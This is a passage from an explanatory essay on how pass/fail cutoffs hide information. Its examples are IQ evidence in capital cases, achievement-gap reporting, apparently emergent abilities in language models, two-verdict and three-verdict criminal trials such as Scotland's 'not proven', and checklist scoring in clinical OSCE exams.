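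Thomas wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*. On his reading, the Eighth Amendment originally banned cruel methods of punishment and does not exempt groups of people from execution. The common law spared people who could not tell right from wrong, but Smith could, and he read at an eleventh-grade level.

Alito is right that five scores give more information than the lowest one alone. Smith's average is 74.6. If each test has an SEM of 3, as the test that gave 72 did, and the errors are independent, the 95% range for the average is about 72 to 77. But the errors may not be independent because, as the majority in Hall's case pointed out, a flawed test can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

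The composite score, which Alito describes as mathematically rigorous, is lower than the average because scoring far below 100 on five tests is rarer than doing so on one. If every pair of tests correlates 0.85, Smith's composite is about 73, with a 95% range from 70.1 to 75.7. If the tests correlate 0.80, the composite is about 72, with a range from 69.4 to 75.2. Under Alito's approach, a court could reject the claim on the scores alone if the correlation is 0.85, but not if it is 0.80. These correlations are only illustrations, since nobody calculated a composite at Smith's hearing.

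Sotomayor also cites a questionable statistical argument from the professional association's brief, which says that because of regression to the mean, the true score of somebody with consistently low scores is probably even lower. Regression to the mean normally implies the opposite. Low scorers have had bad luck more often than good, which is why 19% of those who test at 70 or below have a true IQ above 70. The brief's conclusion makes more sense for composite scores, but for a different reason.

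Better statistics would not end the dispute, because the Court left open whom the law protects. If it protects people with a true IQ of 70 or below, Alito seems right that Smith's grocery shopping can't change his true IQ. But if, as Sotomayor holds, it protects people with a condition for which IQ is one piece of evidence, a judge should consider how Smith coped with daily life.

### Gaps that grow and shrink at the same time

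Measurement error matters less for the average of a large group because high and low errors tend to cancel out. But when somebody reports only the percentage who passed, the position of the cutoff can change the conclusion even if every score is exact.

Take two groups of students whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Group A has a mean of 0 and group B a mean of 0.5. Over a few years, every student improves by 0.25, so the difference between the means stays at 0.5.

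| | A passes | B passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 1, before | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| Cutoff at 1, after | 22.7% | 40.1% | 17.5 |
| Cutoff at −0.5, before | 69.1% | 84.1% | 15.0 |
| Cutoff at −0.5, after | 77.3% | 89.4% | 12.1 |

A state would report that group A was falling further behind if it used the high cutoff, and that the group was catching up if it used the low one.

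A pass rate changes only when students cross the cutoff, and more students cross it when it is near the middle of their group, where scores are most concentrated. The high cutoff is closer to the middle of group B, so B's pass rate rises by 9.3 percentage points and A's by 6.8. With the low cutoff, most of group B had already passed, so B's pass rate rises by only 5.3 points and A's by 8.2. The gap between the two pass rates is largest when the cutoff is halfway between the group means. Before the improvement, the gap would have been 19.7 points with a cutoff of 0.25, but only 4.4 points with a cutoff of 2.

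The gap in pass rates can even shrink when the real difference between the groups grows. If group B improves by 0.30 and group A by 0.25, the real difference grows from 0.50 to 0.55, but with the cutoff at −0.5, the gap in pass rates shrinks from 15.0 percentage points to 13.0.

*Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs* (Holland, 2002) analysed small shifts of this kind and compared two common ways of measuring a gap between groups. One compares the percentage of each group above a fixed score, and the other compares the scores at the same rank in each group, such as the median. Holland showed that the two can easily give contradictory conclusions about whether a gap is growing, and illustrated this with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that the federal government gives to samples of American students. He recommended showing more of the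 distribution alongside any single measure of the gap.

By then the choice of measure was becoming important for policy. The No Child Left Behind Act made the percentage of "proficient" students central to American school reporting, and states and districts often published the percentage in each category without the average scores. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with “proficiency”* that these percentages give a limited and unrepresentative picture of progress, gaps between groups, and changes in those gaps. Schools may also change their teaching in response to a pass mark, but the problem in the table arises even if they don't.

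If only the percentages are available, a statistician can sometimes recover the real gap. *Estimating Achievement Gaps*, which Ho wrote with Sean Reardon, converts each pass rate into a distance from the cutoff in standard deviations and then subtracts. In the table, 15.9% corresponds to 1 standard deviation below the cutoff and 30.9% to half a standard deviation below it, so the difference is 0.5, as it is in the other three rows.

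This conversion works only if both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Suppose group B's scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Before the improvement, the conversion then gives a gap of 0.375 with the high cutoff and 0.75 with the low one. Researchers can check this assumption if the test has several categories, because each boundary gives its own estimate of the gap, and the estimates should agree if the assumption holds. Keeping the average scores would avoid the problem.

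Readers also need to know who set the cutoff. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that in 2024 a much lower percentage of students scored "proficient" on NAEP than on many states' own tests. The tests differ in other ways too, so the cutoffs may not explain the whole gap. But a parent who sees only the word "proficient" can't tell that NAEP and the state may mean different things by it.

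### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A cutoff can also make steady progress look sudden. If a skill improves at a constant rate, the chance of passing stays near zero while the skill is far below the cutoff, climbs quickly near it, and then levels off. AI researchers debated a version of this problem in the early 2020s.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, such as reasoning in several steps. Small models did no better than chance on these tasks, but models above a certain size did much better. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that discontinuous or nonlinear measures produce apparent jumps, while continuous or linear ones show gradual, predictable change.

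Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the scorer gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit, it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A plot of only complete answers will show a long flat line and then a steep rise, even if accuracy per digit has improved steadily.

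Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) states that Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps, and it reports discontinuous changes in small models.

Later work offers good evidence of other cases that right-or-wrong scoring alone doesn't explain. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain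 level. However, even a continuous measure can change sharply, so how sudden a change looks depends partly on the units.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared results across training runs and found that they fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. To check whether exact matching had created the clusters, the researchers scored each answer with a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any single piece of text, and still found two clusters.

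Improvement looks more gradual across large collections of models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. These results don't contradict the other experiments, since an average score over many questions can rise smoothly even if models learn some of the skills abruptly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether abilities emerge suddenly.

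For someone who needs all ten digits, the rise from 11% to 90% is a real improvement, because an answer with one wrong digit may be useless. But a researcher who recorded only complete answers would have seen the success rate rise from 0.1% to 3% while per-digit accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, and could easily have concluded that the model was hardly improving.

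## Guilty or not guilty: what criminal verdicts leave out

Jurors may think it 60%, 90% or 99% likely that the defendant committed the crime, but in most countries a criminal trial can only end in "guilty" or "not guilty". In *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?* (2010), the philosopher Larry Laudan observes that almost everybody takes this two-verdict system for granted, and asks whether it is even satisfactory.

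### Setting the cutoff by the costs of error

A court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. If we can say how bad one mistake is compared with the other, we can calculate a cutoff. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, C the cost of convicting an innocent person and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one:

expected cost of convicting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of acquitting = p × A

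Convicting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C is less than p × A, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + A)

If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. In *Blame, Punishment and Intermediate Options*, the philosopher Martin Smith traces this approach to legal scholars of the late 1960s.

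The probability of guilt needed to convict depends only on how bad a wrongful conviction is relative to a wrongful acquittal. If they are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5, which matches the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If a wrongful conviction is 100 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.99. A death penalty could raise the cutoff by making a wrongful conviction worse. Israel's Supreme Court acquitted John Demjanjuk of Nazi crimes in 1993 because of reasonable doubt, and Dori Deston argues that the judges might have upheld his conviction if the law had allowed a lesser sentence.

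The table uses the ten-to-one ratio.

| Probability of guilt | Innocent people per 1,000 such defendants | Cost of convicting | Cost of acquitting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 5.00 | 0.50 | not guilty |
| 0.90 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | not guilty |
| 0.92 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | guilty |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | guilty |

If a court convicts 1,000 people whose probability of guilt is 0.92, about 80 of them are innocent. At 0.999, only about one is. Both groups receive the same verdict, and in most systems judges officially don't consider the difference at sentencing. Defendants at 0.90 go free, although the evidence against them is almost as strong as at 0.92. With the harms of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal weighted this way, convicting and acquitting are almost equally justified at either point, but for the defendant the choice may mean years in prison.

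Real jurors don't calculate probabilities like this, and legal theorists disagree about whether "guilty" refers to a probability at all. Whiteley (2024), in *The Three-Verdict Problem*, lists four theories, including one on which jurors should convict only if they fully believe that the defendant did it. Even on that theory, evidence can be stronger in one case than in another, so the verdict leaves out how strong the evidence was. But we then can't use the formula to decide where the line should be.

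### Smooth and bumpy laws

The law professor Adam Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the input, such as how reckless a driver was, leads to a gradual change in the output, such as the length of the sentence. In a bumpy law, a small change in the input usually has no effect, but at a certain point it changes the output sharply. In Arkansas, for example, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. Dealers at 100 feet and 900 feet face the same increase, and a dealer at 1,001 feet faces none.

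The standard of proof is also bumpy, because a small difference in the strength of the evidence can change the verdict. Most trials have other bumps before that point. For example, a defendant whose use of force was barely reasonable goes home, while one whose use of force was slightly unreasonable may spend several years in prison.

Kolber argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021) that a mistake about where to draw a line does more damage under a bumpy law than under a smooth one. Suppose the right speed limit is 60 miles per hour, but the council sets it at 58. If the fine is a flat $100, a driver going 59 pays $100 but should have paid nothing. If the fine is $10 for each mile per hour over the limit, the same driver pays $10.

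The smooth fine also overcharges everybody who drives faster than 60, by $20 each. If many people do, the total overpayment could be larger than under the flat fine. Kolber's argument therefore works best where one large error is worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount, which seems plausible for prison sentences.

Juries are especially likely to put the line in the wrong place because they know so little about it. In many American states, a reckless killing is murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and otherwise manslaughter. Judges normally don't tell jurors what sentence each crime carries, and they avoid describing earlier cases. Kolber compares this to lining up 100 women by height and asking somebody to mark where "tall" begins, without explaining whether it means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. If jurors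 knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years and murder at least eleven, they could at least ask which range the defendant deserved. (This assumes that we can rank cases by recklessness, which may not be true of borderline ones.)

Kolber accepts that bumpy laws can make cases cheaper to decide, limit the discretion of officials and give people clearer notice of what the law forbids. Judges can smooth out some of the bumps at sentencing, although minimum sentences restrict this. But judges are supposed to base the sentence on how serious the crime was, not on how sure the court is that the defendant committed it.

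### The case for a third verdict

Courts haven't always kept these two questions apart. Under medieval European law, full proof of a serious crime required two witnesses, but a single witness could amount to "half proof" and justify a lighter penalty. In *Half the Guilt*, Fisher (2021) uses this history to argue that all-or-nothing guilt isn't natural, and imagines several grades of conviction with longer sentences for stronger evidence. Some modern juries already do something similar when they choose between death and life imprisonment, where lingering doubt about guilt has become a common reason for choosing life.

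Smith uses a commute to explain why a middle option can be attractive. Walking through the park is best if it stays dry, and the subway is best if it rains. Walking through the city, which offers some shelter, is never the best choice in hindsight, but it can be the most sensible one for someone who doesn't know whether it will rain.

Picinali's *Justice In-Between* (2019) applies decision theory to the same idea in criminal trials. A court would have two standards of proof instead of one, and a defendant whose case fell between them would receive an intermediate verdict, possibly with a lighter sanction. Picinali later proposed a "conditional acquittal", a third option between guilty and not guilty (*Conditional Acquittal*, 2024).

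Suppose again that acquitting a guilty person costs 1 and convicting an innocent person costs 10. An intermediate sanction costs 2 if the person is innocent, because it does some harm, and 0.4 if the person is guilty, because it is too lenient. Its expected cost is

2 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = 2 − 1.6p

This is lower than the expected loss from acquitting, p, when p is above 2/2.6, or about 0.77, and lower than the expected loss from convicting, 10 − 10p, when p is below 8/8.4, or about 0.95.

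| Probability of guilt | Acquit | Intermediate sanction | Convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.88 | 3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.72** | 2.00 |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | **0.54** | 0.90 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.45 | **0.30** |

The intermediate sanction helps most at the old cutoff, where acquitting and convicting are equally bad. It reduces the expected loss there by 40%.

Halving the punishment may not work. If a half sentence does exactly half as much harm in each case, 5 if the person is innocent and 0.5 if guilty, its expected harm is always the average of the expected harms of full punishment and acquittal. An average can't be lower than both numbers, so the half sentence is never better than both other options, and at the cutoff all three are equal.

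Smith sets out Picinali's general condition for a useful intermediate option, which simplifies to a sum of two shares. The first is the harm the sanction does to an innocent person, as a share of the harm of a full conviction. The second is the harm of letting a guilty person off with that sanction, as a share of the harm of a full acquittal. The option is best at some probability of guilt only if the two shares add up to less than 1. The option in the table meets this condition, with shares of 0.2 and 0.4. The half sentence does not, because its shares are 0.5 and 0.5.

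This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Fisher argues that many offenders care more about the chance of punishment than about its length, so a short sentence may deter more than half as much as one twice as long. But if the first years in prison are hardest for guilty people, they are presumably hardest for innocent people too. If the good done by punishing the guilty and the harm done by punishing the innocent are both proportional to the prisoner's suffering, the two shares always add up to exactly 1 and the middle option never wins.

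The case for a third verdict therefore depends on the benefit of punishment levelling off before the harm does. Suppose half a sentence achieves three quarters of what the full sentence would if the defendant is guilty, but does half the harm if the defendant is innocent. The loss from a half sentence is then 5 for an innocent defendant and 0.25 for a guilty one, and the half sentence is the best choice when the probability of guilt is between about 0.87 and 0.95. Whether real punishments work like this is an empirical question.

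### Punishing people who would have gone free

In the example, courts would begin to punish people at a 0.77 probability of guilt. Of 100 defendants at 0.80, about 80 are guilty. Today all 100 go free, for a total loss of 80. The intermediate sanction reduces the loss to 72 but punishes about 20 innocent people. Many people would reject that trade even if they accepted every number, because they see proof beyond reasonable doubt as a limit on what the state may do to its citizens. In an earlier article, Fisher called this a strong case against scaling punishment to probability.

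In *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, the economists Ron Siegel and Bruno Strulovici (2019) propose a solution that sends nobody new to prison. They leave the line between acquittal and conviction where it is and divide convictions into two groups by the probability of guilt. If every convicted person gets the same sentence, the best length is a compromise, too long for people whose probability of guilt is 0.92 and too short for those at 0.999. Shortening the sentence for the less certain group is therefore an improvement, even if nobody else's sentence changes. Siegel and Strulovici prove that such an improvement always exists in their model, even when deterrence matters a lot.

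This meets the objection but gives up much of what Picinali's proposal offers. With the values in the table, only defendants whose probability of guilt is between about 0.91 and 0.95 would receive the intermediate sanction, and those between 0.77 and 0.91 would still go free. Jurors might also convict more readily if they knew that weaker evidence led to a shorter sentence. Siegel and Strulovici discuss ways to prevent this.

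Smith's own objection comes from how people blame each other. Suppose a reliable witness tells a school principal that a student called Roger defaced some textbooks, and the principal gives Roger a week of detention. If a second witness confirmed the story, the principal wouldn't add days. If an alibi emerges, the principal may cancel the detention, but it would be strange to cut it to two days because Roger might not have done it. How much people blame someone depends on how bad the act was, and the evidence determines only whether they blame that person at all.

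A short detention for Roger would meet the conditions for an intermediate option, just as a short prison sentence would. Smith therefore thinks if Picinali's argument works for courts, it should work for blame too. That conclusion is hard to accept, so the argument is probably flawed. Smith suggests there may be moral limits on what we can do to reduce expected costs, or that the good of a correct conviction and the harm of a wrong one may not be measurable on the same scale.

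Smith seems right about Roger, but the comparison is less convincing for severe punishments. Jurors who spare a defendant's life because of lingering doubt are adjusting the penalty to the evidence, and few people would find that strange. We also adjust precautions to the evidence. A principal who can't tell whether Roger did it might reasonably keep the new textbooks in a locked cupboard. An intermediate verdict would be easier to defend if it served as a precaution, like the locked cupboard, than if it served as a punishment, like the detention, but Smith expects that any useful version would have to place a significant burden on the defendant.

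Siegel and Strulovici also show that having two kinds of acquittal can be beneficial when a trial carries a stigma. Neither leads to a sentence, but one leaves the defendant under more suspicion. Scotland had a system like this for about three centuries.

### Scotland's "not proven"

Scottish juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The third verdict was a historical accident. In the seventeenth century, courts began asking juries to say whether particular facts were proven or not proven. Juries regained the right to answer "not guilty" in 1728 but also kept using "not proven", as Chalmers, Leverick and Munro explain in *Beyond doubt* (2025). "Not proven" had the same legal effect as "not guilty", so Smith doubts that it was an intermediate option in Picinali's sense.

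Nobody told jurors how the two acquittals, "not guilty" and "not proven", differed. Whiteley describes two nineteenth-century interpretations. The jurist A. V. Dicey took "not guilty" to mean that the jury was convinced of the defendant's innocence, and "not proven" to cover everything between innocence and guilt. William Forsyth thought that "not guilty" already covered every failure of proof, so "not proven" had to mean that the jury had come close to convicting. People could therefore take the same "not proven" verdict as neutral or as a serious accusation, depending on which interpretation they held.

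The Scottish Government's 2019 study, *Scottish jury research*, tested the effects of the not proven verdict. The law prevented the researchers from asking real jurors about their deliberations, so they showed a video of a staged rape or assault trial to 863 mock jurors on 64 juries. Each jury then had up to 90 minutes to reach a verdict. Half the juries had two verdicts to choose from, and half had not proven as a third. The researchers also varied the size of the jury and whether it had to be unanimous, and they made the evidence finely balanced.

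| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors who favoured "guilty" before deliberating | 38% | 28% |
| Jurors who favoured "guilty" afterwards | 31% | 22% |
| Juries that returned "guilty" | 3 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Juries that returned "not guilty" | 24 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Juries that returned "not proven" | not available | 24 of 32 |
| Juries that reached no verdict | 5 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

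Individual jurors were less likely to favour conviction when they had the third verdict. The juries' verdicts did not differ significantly, but with 64 juries the study could have detected only a large difference. The gap in individual jurors' views existed before they discussed the case, so group discussion can't be the only cause. It was statistically significant in the assault trial, where 25% of jurors supported "guilty" after deliberation with two verdicts and 13% did with three. In the rape trial the figures were 37% and 30%, and the difference could have been due to chance.

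The formula suggests one possible reason why a second way to acquit could change a juror's mind about convicting. Jurors in the study expected "not proven" to leave a stigma, so some may have thought that giving a guilty person this verdict was less bad than a clean acquittal. If "not proven" halves the harm of acquitting the guilty, from 1 to 0.5, and does no extra harm to the innocent, the cutoff for conviction rises from 10/11, or about 0.91, to 10/10.5, or about 0.95. A juror who is 93% sure would then switch from "guilty" to "not proven".

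The larger effect was on the acquittals. Of the 26 three-verdict juries that acquitted, 24 chose "not proven", so the verdict did little to distinguish one acquitted defendant from another. In real Scottish courts in 2017–18, "not proven" made up only 17% of acquittals, although it made up 35% in cases of rape and attempted rape. The finely balanced evidence in the mock trials probably explains much of the difference.

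Jurors also disagreed about what "not proven" meant. Many thought it was for somebody who was probably guilty, and some wrongly believed that the prosecution could try the person again. One juror described the stigma as "you walk away innocent, but everybody knows".

### The abolition of the third verdict

The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in September 2025, by 71 votes to 46 according to King's *From three verdicts to two*. The change applies to new trials from 1 January 2026. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the Justice Secretary, Angela Constance, argued that the verdict was widely misunderstood, could devastate complainers (the Scottish term for alleged victims) and could leave a stigma on the accused.

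Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, who had worked on the mock-jury study, also supported abolition. They accept that the verdict may have made jurors less likely to convict, but point out that this could protect guilty defendants as easily as innocent ones. They also argue that jurors used it as a compromise to end deliberations early. The researchers did see jurors do this, but on average the juries offered three verdicts deliberated as long as the others and discussed as many issues.

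Many lawyers wanted to keep the not proven verdict. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) calls it a longstanding safeguard against miscarriages of justice. In an earlier public consultation, 62% of respondents preferred two verdicts, but the Law Society of Scotland's *Majority favour two verdicts* reports that 19 of the 30 respondents who had served on a jury wanted to keep all three, as did five of the six who had faced criminal charges. The advocate John Scott objected that the mock trials lasted only an hour and that 64 juries were too few to justify such a change, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Lawyers sound note of caution over political moves to abolish 'not proven'*.

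Parliament responded to the worry about wrongful convictions by raising a second cutoff, the number of votes needed to convict. Scottish juries have 15 members, and a conviction now takes ten votes instead of eight. The Scottish Government (2024) had given the example of a jury with seven votes for "guilty", five for "not guilty" and three for "not proven", which would acquit under the old system. With only two verdicts, the three "not proven" jurors have to choose a side. If eight votes were still enough, only one of them would need to choose "guilty" for the jury to convict, but with ten required, all three would.

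Chalmers and colleagues say the combined effect is hard to predict because no experiment has tested this majority rule. The new system also leaves out how divided the jury was. Votes of ten to five and fifteen to none for conviction both produce "guilty", while a vote of nine to six for conviction produces the same "not guilty" as a unanimous acquittal.

### Israel's acquittal for doubt

Israel still has two kinds of acquittal, and the difference has legal consequences. Judges decide criminal cases without juries, and the statute provides only for conviction or acquittal. *Two Kinds of Acquittals* (Vaki and Rabin, 2020) describes how judges created the second kind. In 1949 a Tel Aviv court acquitted a murder defendant "on the basis of doubt" without further explanation. Two years later the Supreme Court defined the phrase. If the judge accepts the defendant's explanation, the acquittal is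 full. If the explanation is reasonable but the judge can't decide whether to believe it, the acquittal is for doubt.

In Israel, a defendant acquitted because of doubt receives no sentence but may find it harder to get compensation for time in custody. The acquittal doesn't prevent disciplinary proceedings over the same events, and it can block an appointment to the civil service or give an employer grounds for dismissal. These consequences make it closer to an intermediate sanction than Scotland's "not proven" verdict was. Italy also distinguishes a full acquittal from one for lack of evidence, but it lets defendants appeal to obtain a full acquittal. Vaki and Rabin found that Israel's courts had refused every such request.

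Supporters of the distinction argue that it protects people who are clearly innocent, because with only one kind of acquittal, the public might suspect that anyone acquitted was let off only because some doubt remained. The distinction also lets a court tell a complainant that it has not rejected their account. Vaki and Rabin still want to abolish it, because they think the law should presume that everyone whose guilt the state has failed to prove is innocent. On this view, a verdict should hide how close the court came to convicting.

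Israeli courts use the second kind of acquittal both for borderline cases, where the evidence falls just short of proof, and for ties, where two opposite accounts seem equally likely. In the formula's terms, a defendant at 0.90 and one at 0.50 can receive the same label and face the same difficulties with compensation or a job.

Judges, unlike juries, give written reasons, so they can record their doubts without a separate verdict. In 2012 Justice Neal Hendel of Israel's Supreme Court wrote that a court may note incriminating evidence in its reasons but should not end its judgment by acquitting "on the basis of doubt". His remark was not binding, and courts continued to use the phrase. Vaki and Rabin present the counterargument that moving the doubt into the reasons may not help the defendant much, because an employer or a neighbour can read those too.

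## Clinical checklists and the loss of context

An examiner who marks a medical student on a checklist may have only boxes to tick, with no space to explain a doubtful mark as a judge can explain a doubtful acquittal. Medical schools adopted checklists because examiners' overall impressions had proved unreliable. The US National Board of Medical Examiners dropped its oral clinical exam after finding that different examiners' marks correlated poorly, as Newble recounts in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* (2004).

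In the 1970s, Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed a replacement, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which uses timed stations, checklists and global ratings. Each station usually lasts 5 to 10 minutes and has one task, such as asking about chest pain or explaining a medicine. The patient is often simulated, played by someone who has learned to act the same part for every student. In some exams, the simulated patients fill in the scoring forms instead of examiners.

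Some medical schools and licensing bodies use examiners' global ratings to set the checklist's pass mark. Each examiner completes the checklist and separately rates the student's overall performance as pass, borderline or fail. If the borderline students at a station average 12 ticks out of 20, the pass mark is 12. A student with 11 ticks then fails the station, even if the examiner thought the consultation was good.

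Newble warns that it is easy to write a checklist that examiners mark consistently but that doesn't reflect how well the student did the task. The form includes "asks about smoking" because that is easy to define, but it may leave out "notices that the patient is frightened," which is harder to define. Doctors also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* cites a review of 29 papers on developing these exams, only 41% of which described how the checklist was developed.

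### Two consultations about a headache

Suppose a simulated patient has a severe headache that reached its worst within seconds. This can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and the patient needs to go to hospital immediately. The table shows an invented checklist for this station, with the minute at which each candidate met each criterion, although a real form would have only the ticks.

| Criterion | Candidate A | Candidate B |
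|---|---|---|
| Introduces themselves | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Asks where the pain is | minute 1 | not met |
| Asks about sleep and stress | minute 2 | not met |
| Asks about alcohol | minute 3 | not met |
| Asks about medicines | minute 5 | minute 2 |
| Asks about flashing lights | minute 6 | not met |
| Asks how quickly the pain came on | minute 8 | minute 1 |
| Asks about a stiff neck | not met | minute 2 |
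| Asks about migraine in the family | minute 9 | not met |
| Sends the patient to hospital | minute 10 | minute 3 |
| Ticks | 9 | 5 |

Candidate A works through a memorised list. In the eighth minute the patient says the headache came on like a blow to the head, and A then asks whether any relatives have migraines. Candidate B asks about the onset first, and the answer makes most of the other questions unnecessary. Sleep, alcohol and family history could matter for an ordinary headache, but asking about them here only delays calling an ambulance. If the pass mark is six checklist items, A passes and B fails, although most experienced doctors would surely prefer B.

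The ticks don't record the order or timing of the questions. A candidate could meet all ten criteria in any of 3,628,800 orders (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1), and the completed form would look the same. The relevance of a question is harder to record, because it depends on what the patient has just said and the criteria are fixed before the consultation begins.

A checklist can be improved by keeping only the criteria that help to distinguish between the possible diagnoses. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) used six cases written by teachers at four Chicago-area medical schools, each with about 20 criteria. Four clinicians picked out the criteria that helped to distinguish between diagnoses. When the researchers scored 155 students on only those criteria, the internal consistency of the scores (how far students who did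 well on one criterion also did well on the others) rose from 0.80 to 0.92. The simulated patients had also marked those criteria more accurately.

On the headache station, such a list might keep only the questions about onset, stiff neck and medicines, and the decision to send the patient to hospital. B would then get four out of four and A three. That ranks them correctly, but A still gets full credit for a decision that came seven minutes late. Whoever writes the checklist could add "within five minutes" to that criterion, but couldn't foresee every way a consultation might go wrong.

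### Experienced doctors with fewer ticks

Candidate B is invented, but there is some evidence that real experts lose marks this way. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) describes the usual explanation, which is that beginners collect a lot of information without much structure, while experts concentrate on what matters and skip less relevant steps.

The claim that checklists miss growing expertise comes mainly from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. They compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students working in hospitals), 14 family medicine residents and 14 family physicians. Each participant interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes each. The family physicians received significantly higher global ratings than the clerks and residents, but significantly lower checklist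 scores.

This reversal is striking, but the study had only 42 participants and two stations. Newble notes that performance on one clinical problem is a very poor guide to performance on another, even a similar one, and that an OSCE may need four to eight hours of testing to be reliable on its own. Psychiatric interviews may also be unusually hard to score with a checklist.

The family physicians may also have been out of practice at taking exams. Mahmoud cites an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions and did better on the checklist than on broader ratings. Students who expected the ratings asked more open questions and did better on the ratings. Clerks and residents presumably know which actions earn checklist points, so some of the gap that Hodges and colleagues found may reflect familiarity with the exam rather than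 expertise.

A follow-up study shows how hard it is to write down what the experts did differently. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) recorded interviews by three groups of the same kinds and sizes as in the earlier study, and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the experts said. The rest included sympathetic comments, explanations and summaries. When the researchers plotted the utterances over time, only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between the groups. They recommended giving credit for the order and organisation of questions, but concluded that the patterns were too subtle to count. Adding criteria to the checklist may therefore not recover what the observers saw.

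Wood and Pugh (2019) tested the claim on a wider range of cases. They analysed three rounds of a nine-station exam, 27 stations in total, taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Ratings and checklist scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings alone rose at only one.

Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive to training as rating scales at most stations. Both scores rose equally at only 13 of the 27 stations, so Wood and Pugh must also be counting some of the others, perhaps including ones where neither score rose. Still, if the 1999 pattern were general, it should have appeared at more than one station.

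The two studies don't quite contradict each other. Wood and Pugh compared doctors who were all still in training, while the low checklist scores in 1999 came from physicians who had finished training. Thoroughness may improve during the first few years and decline later, when doctors have learned what they can safely leave out. Researchers would need to test experienced specialists at many stations to find out.

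### What a rise with training can show

Both studies treat a score that rises with training as a sign that the score measures skill. This check is useful but fairly weak, because age also rises with training and does not measure skill. Observers may also give higher ratings to people who seem confident, and confidence probably grows with experience whether or not skill does.

A University of Ottawa thesis, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, used two cases, depression and delirium, from a licensing exam with 1,587 candidates. One physician filled in a checklist and another a rating scale, and both also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient. The rating scales had higher internal consistency than the checklists (0.87 and 0.79, against 0.55 and 0.64). But the rating-scale scores correlated most strongly with the ratings of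 interaction, so they may have partly measured the candidate's manner rather than the clinical skill the examiners wanted to assess.

A score that falls with training can also be accurate. If experienced doctors wash their hands less often than students, they should get fewer ticks on a checklist that includes hand washing. To tell whether a skipped step shows expertise or carelessness, we need to know whether the step mattered for that patient.

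Showing that a score predicts something outside the exam, such as how well doctors treat later patients, would be more convincing than comparing training levels. Mahmoud cites earlier work by van der Vleuten in which global ratings predicted future performance better than checklists did.

### Similar rankings, different failures

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) provides the largest body of evidence. It covers 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, that used both a yes-or-no checklist and a graded rating in simulated clinical tasks. In the 16 studies that could be pooled, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76. The table gives the pooled reliabilities, where 1 would be perfect.

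| | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between observers | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Consistency between items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

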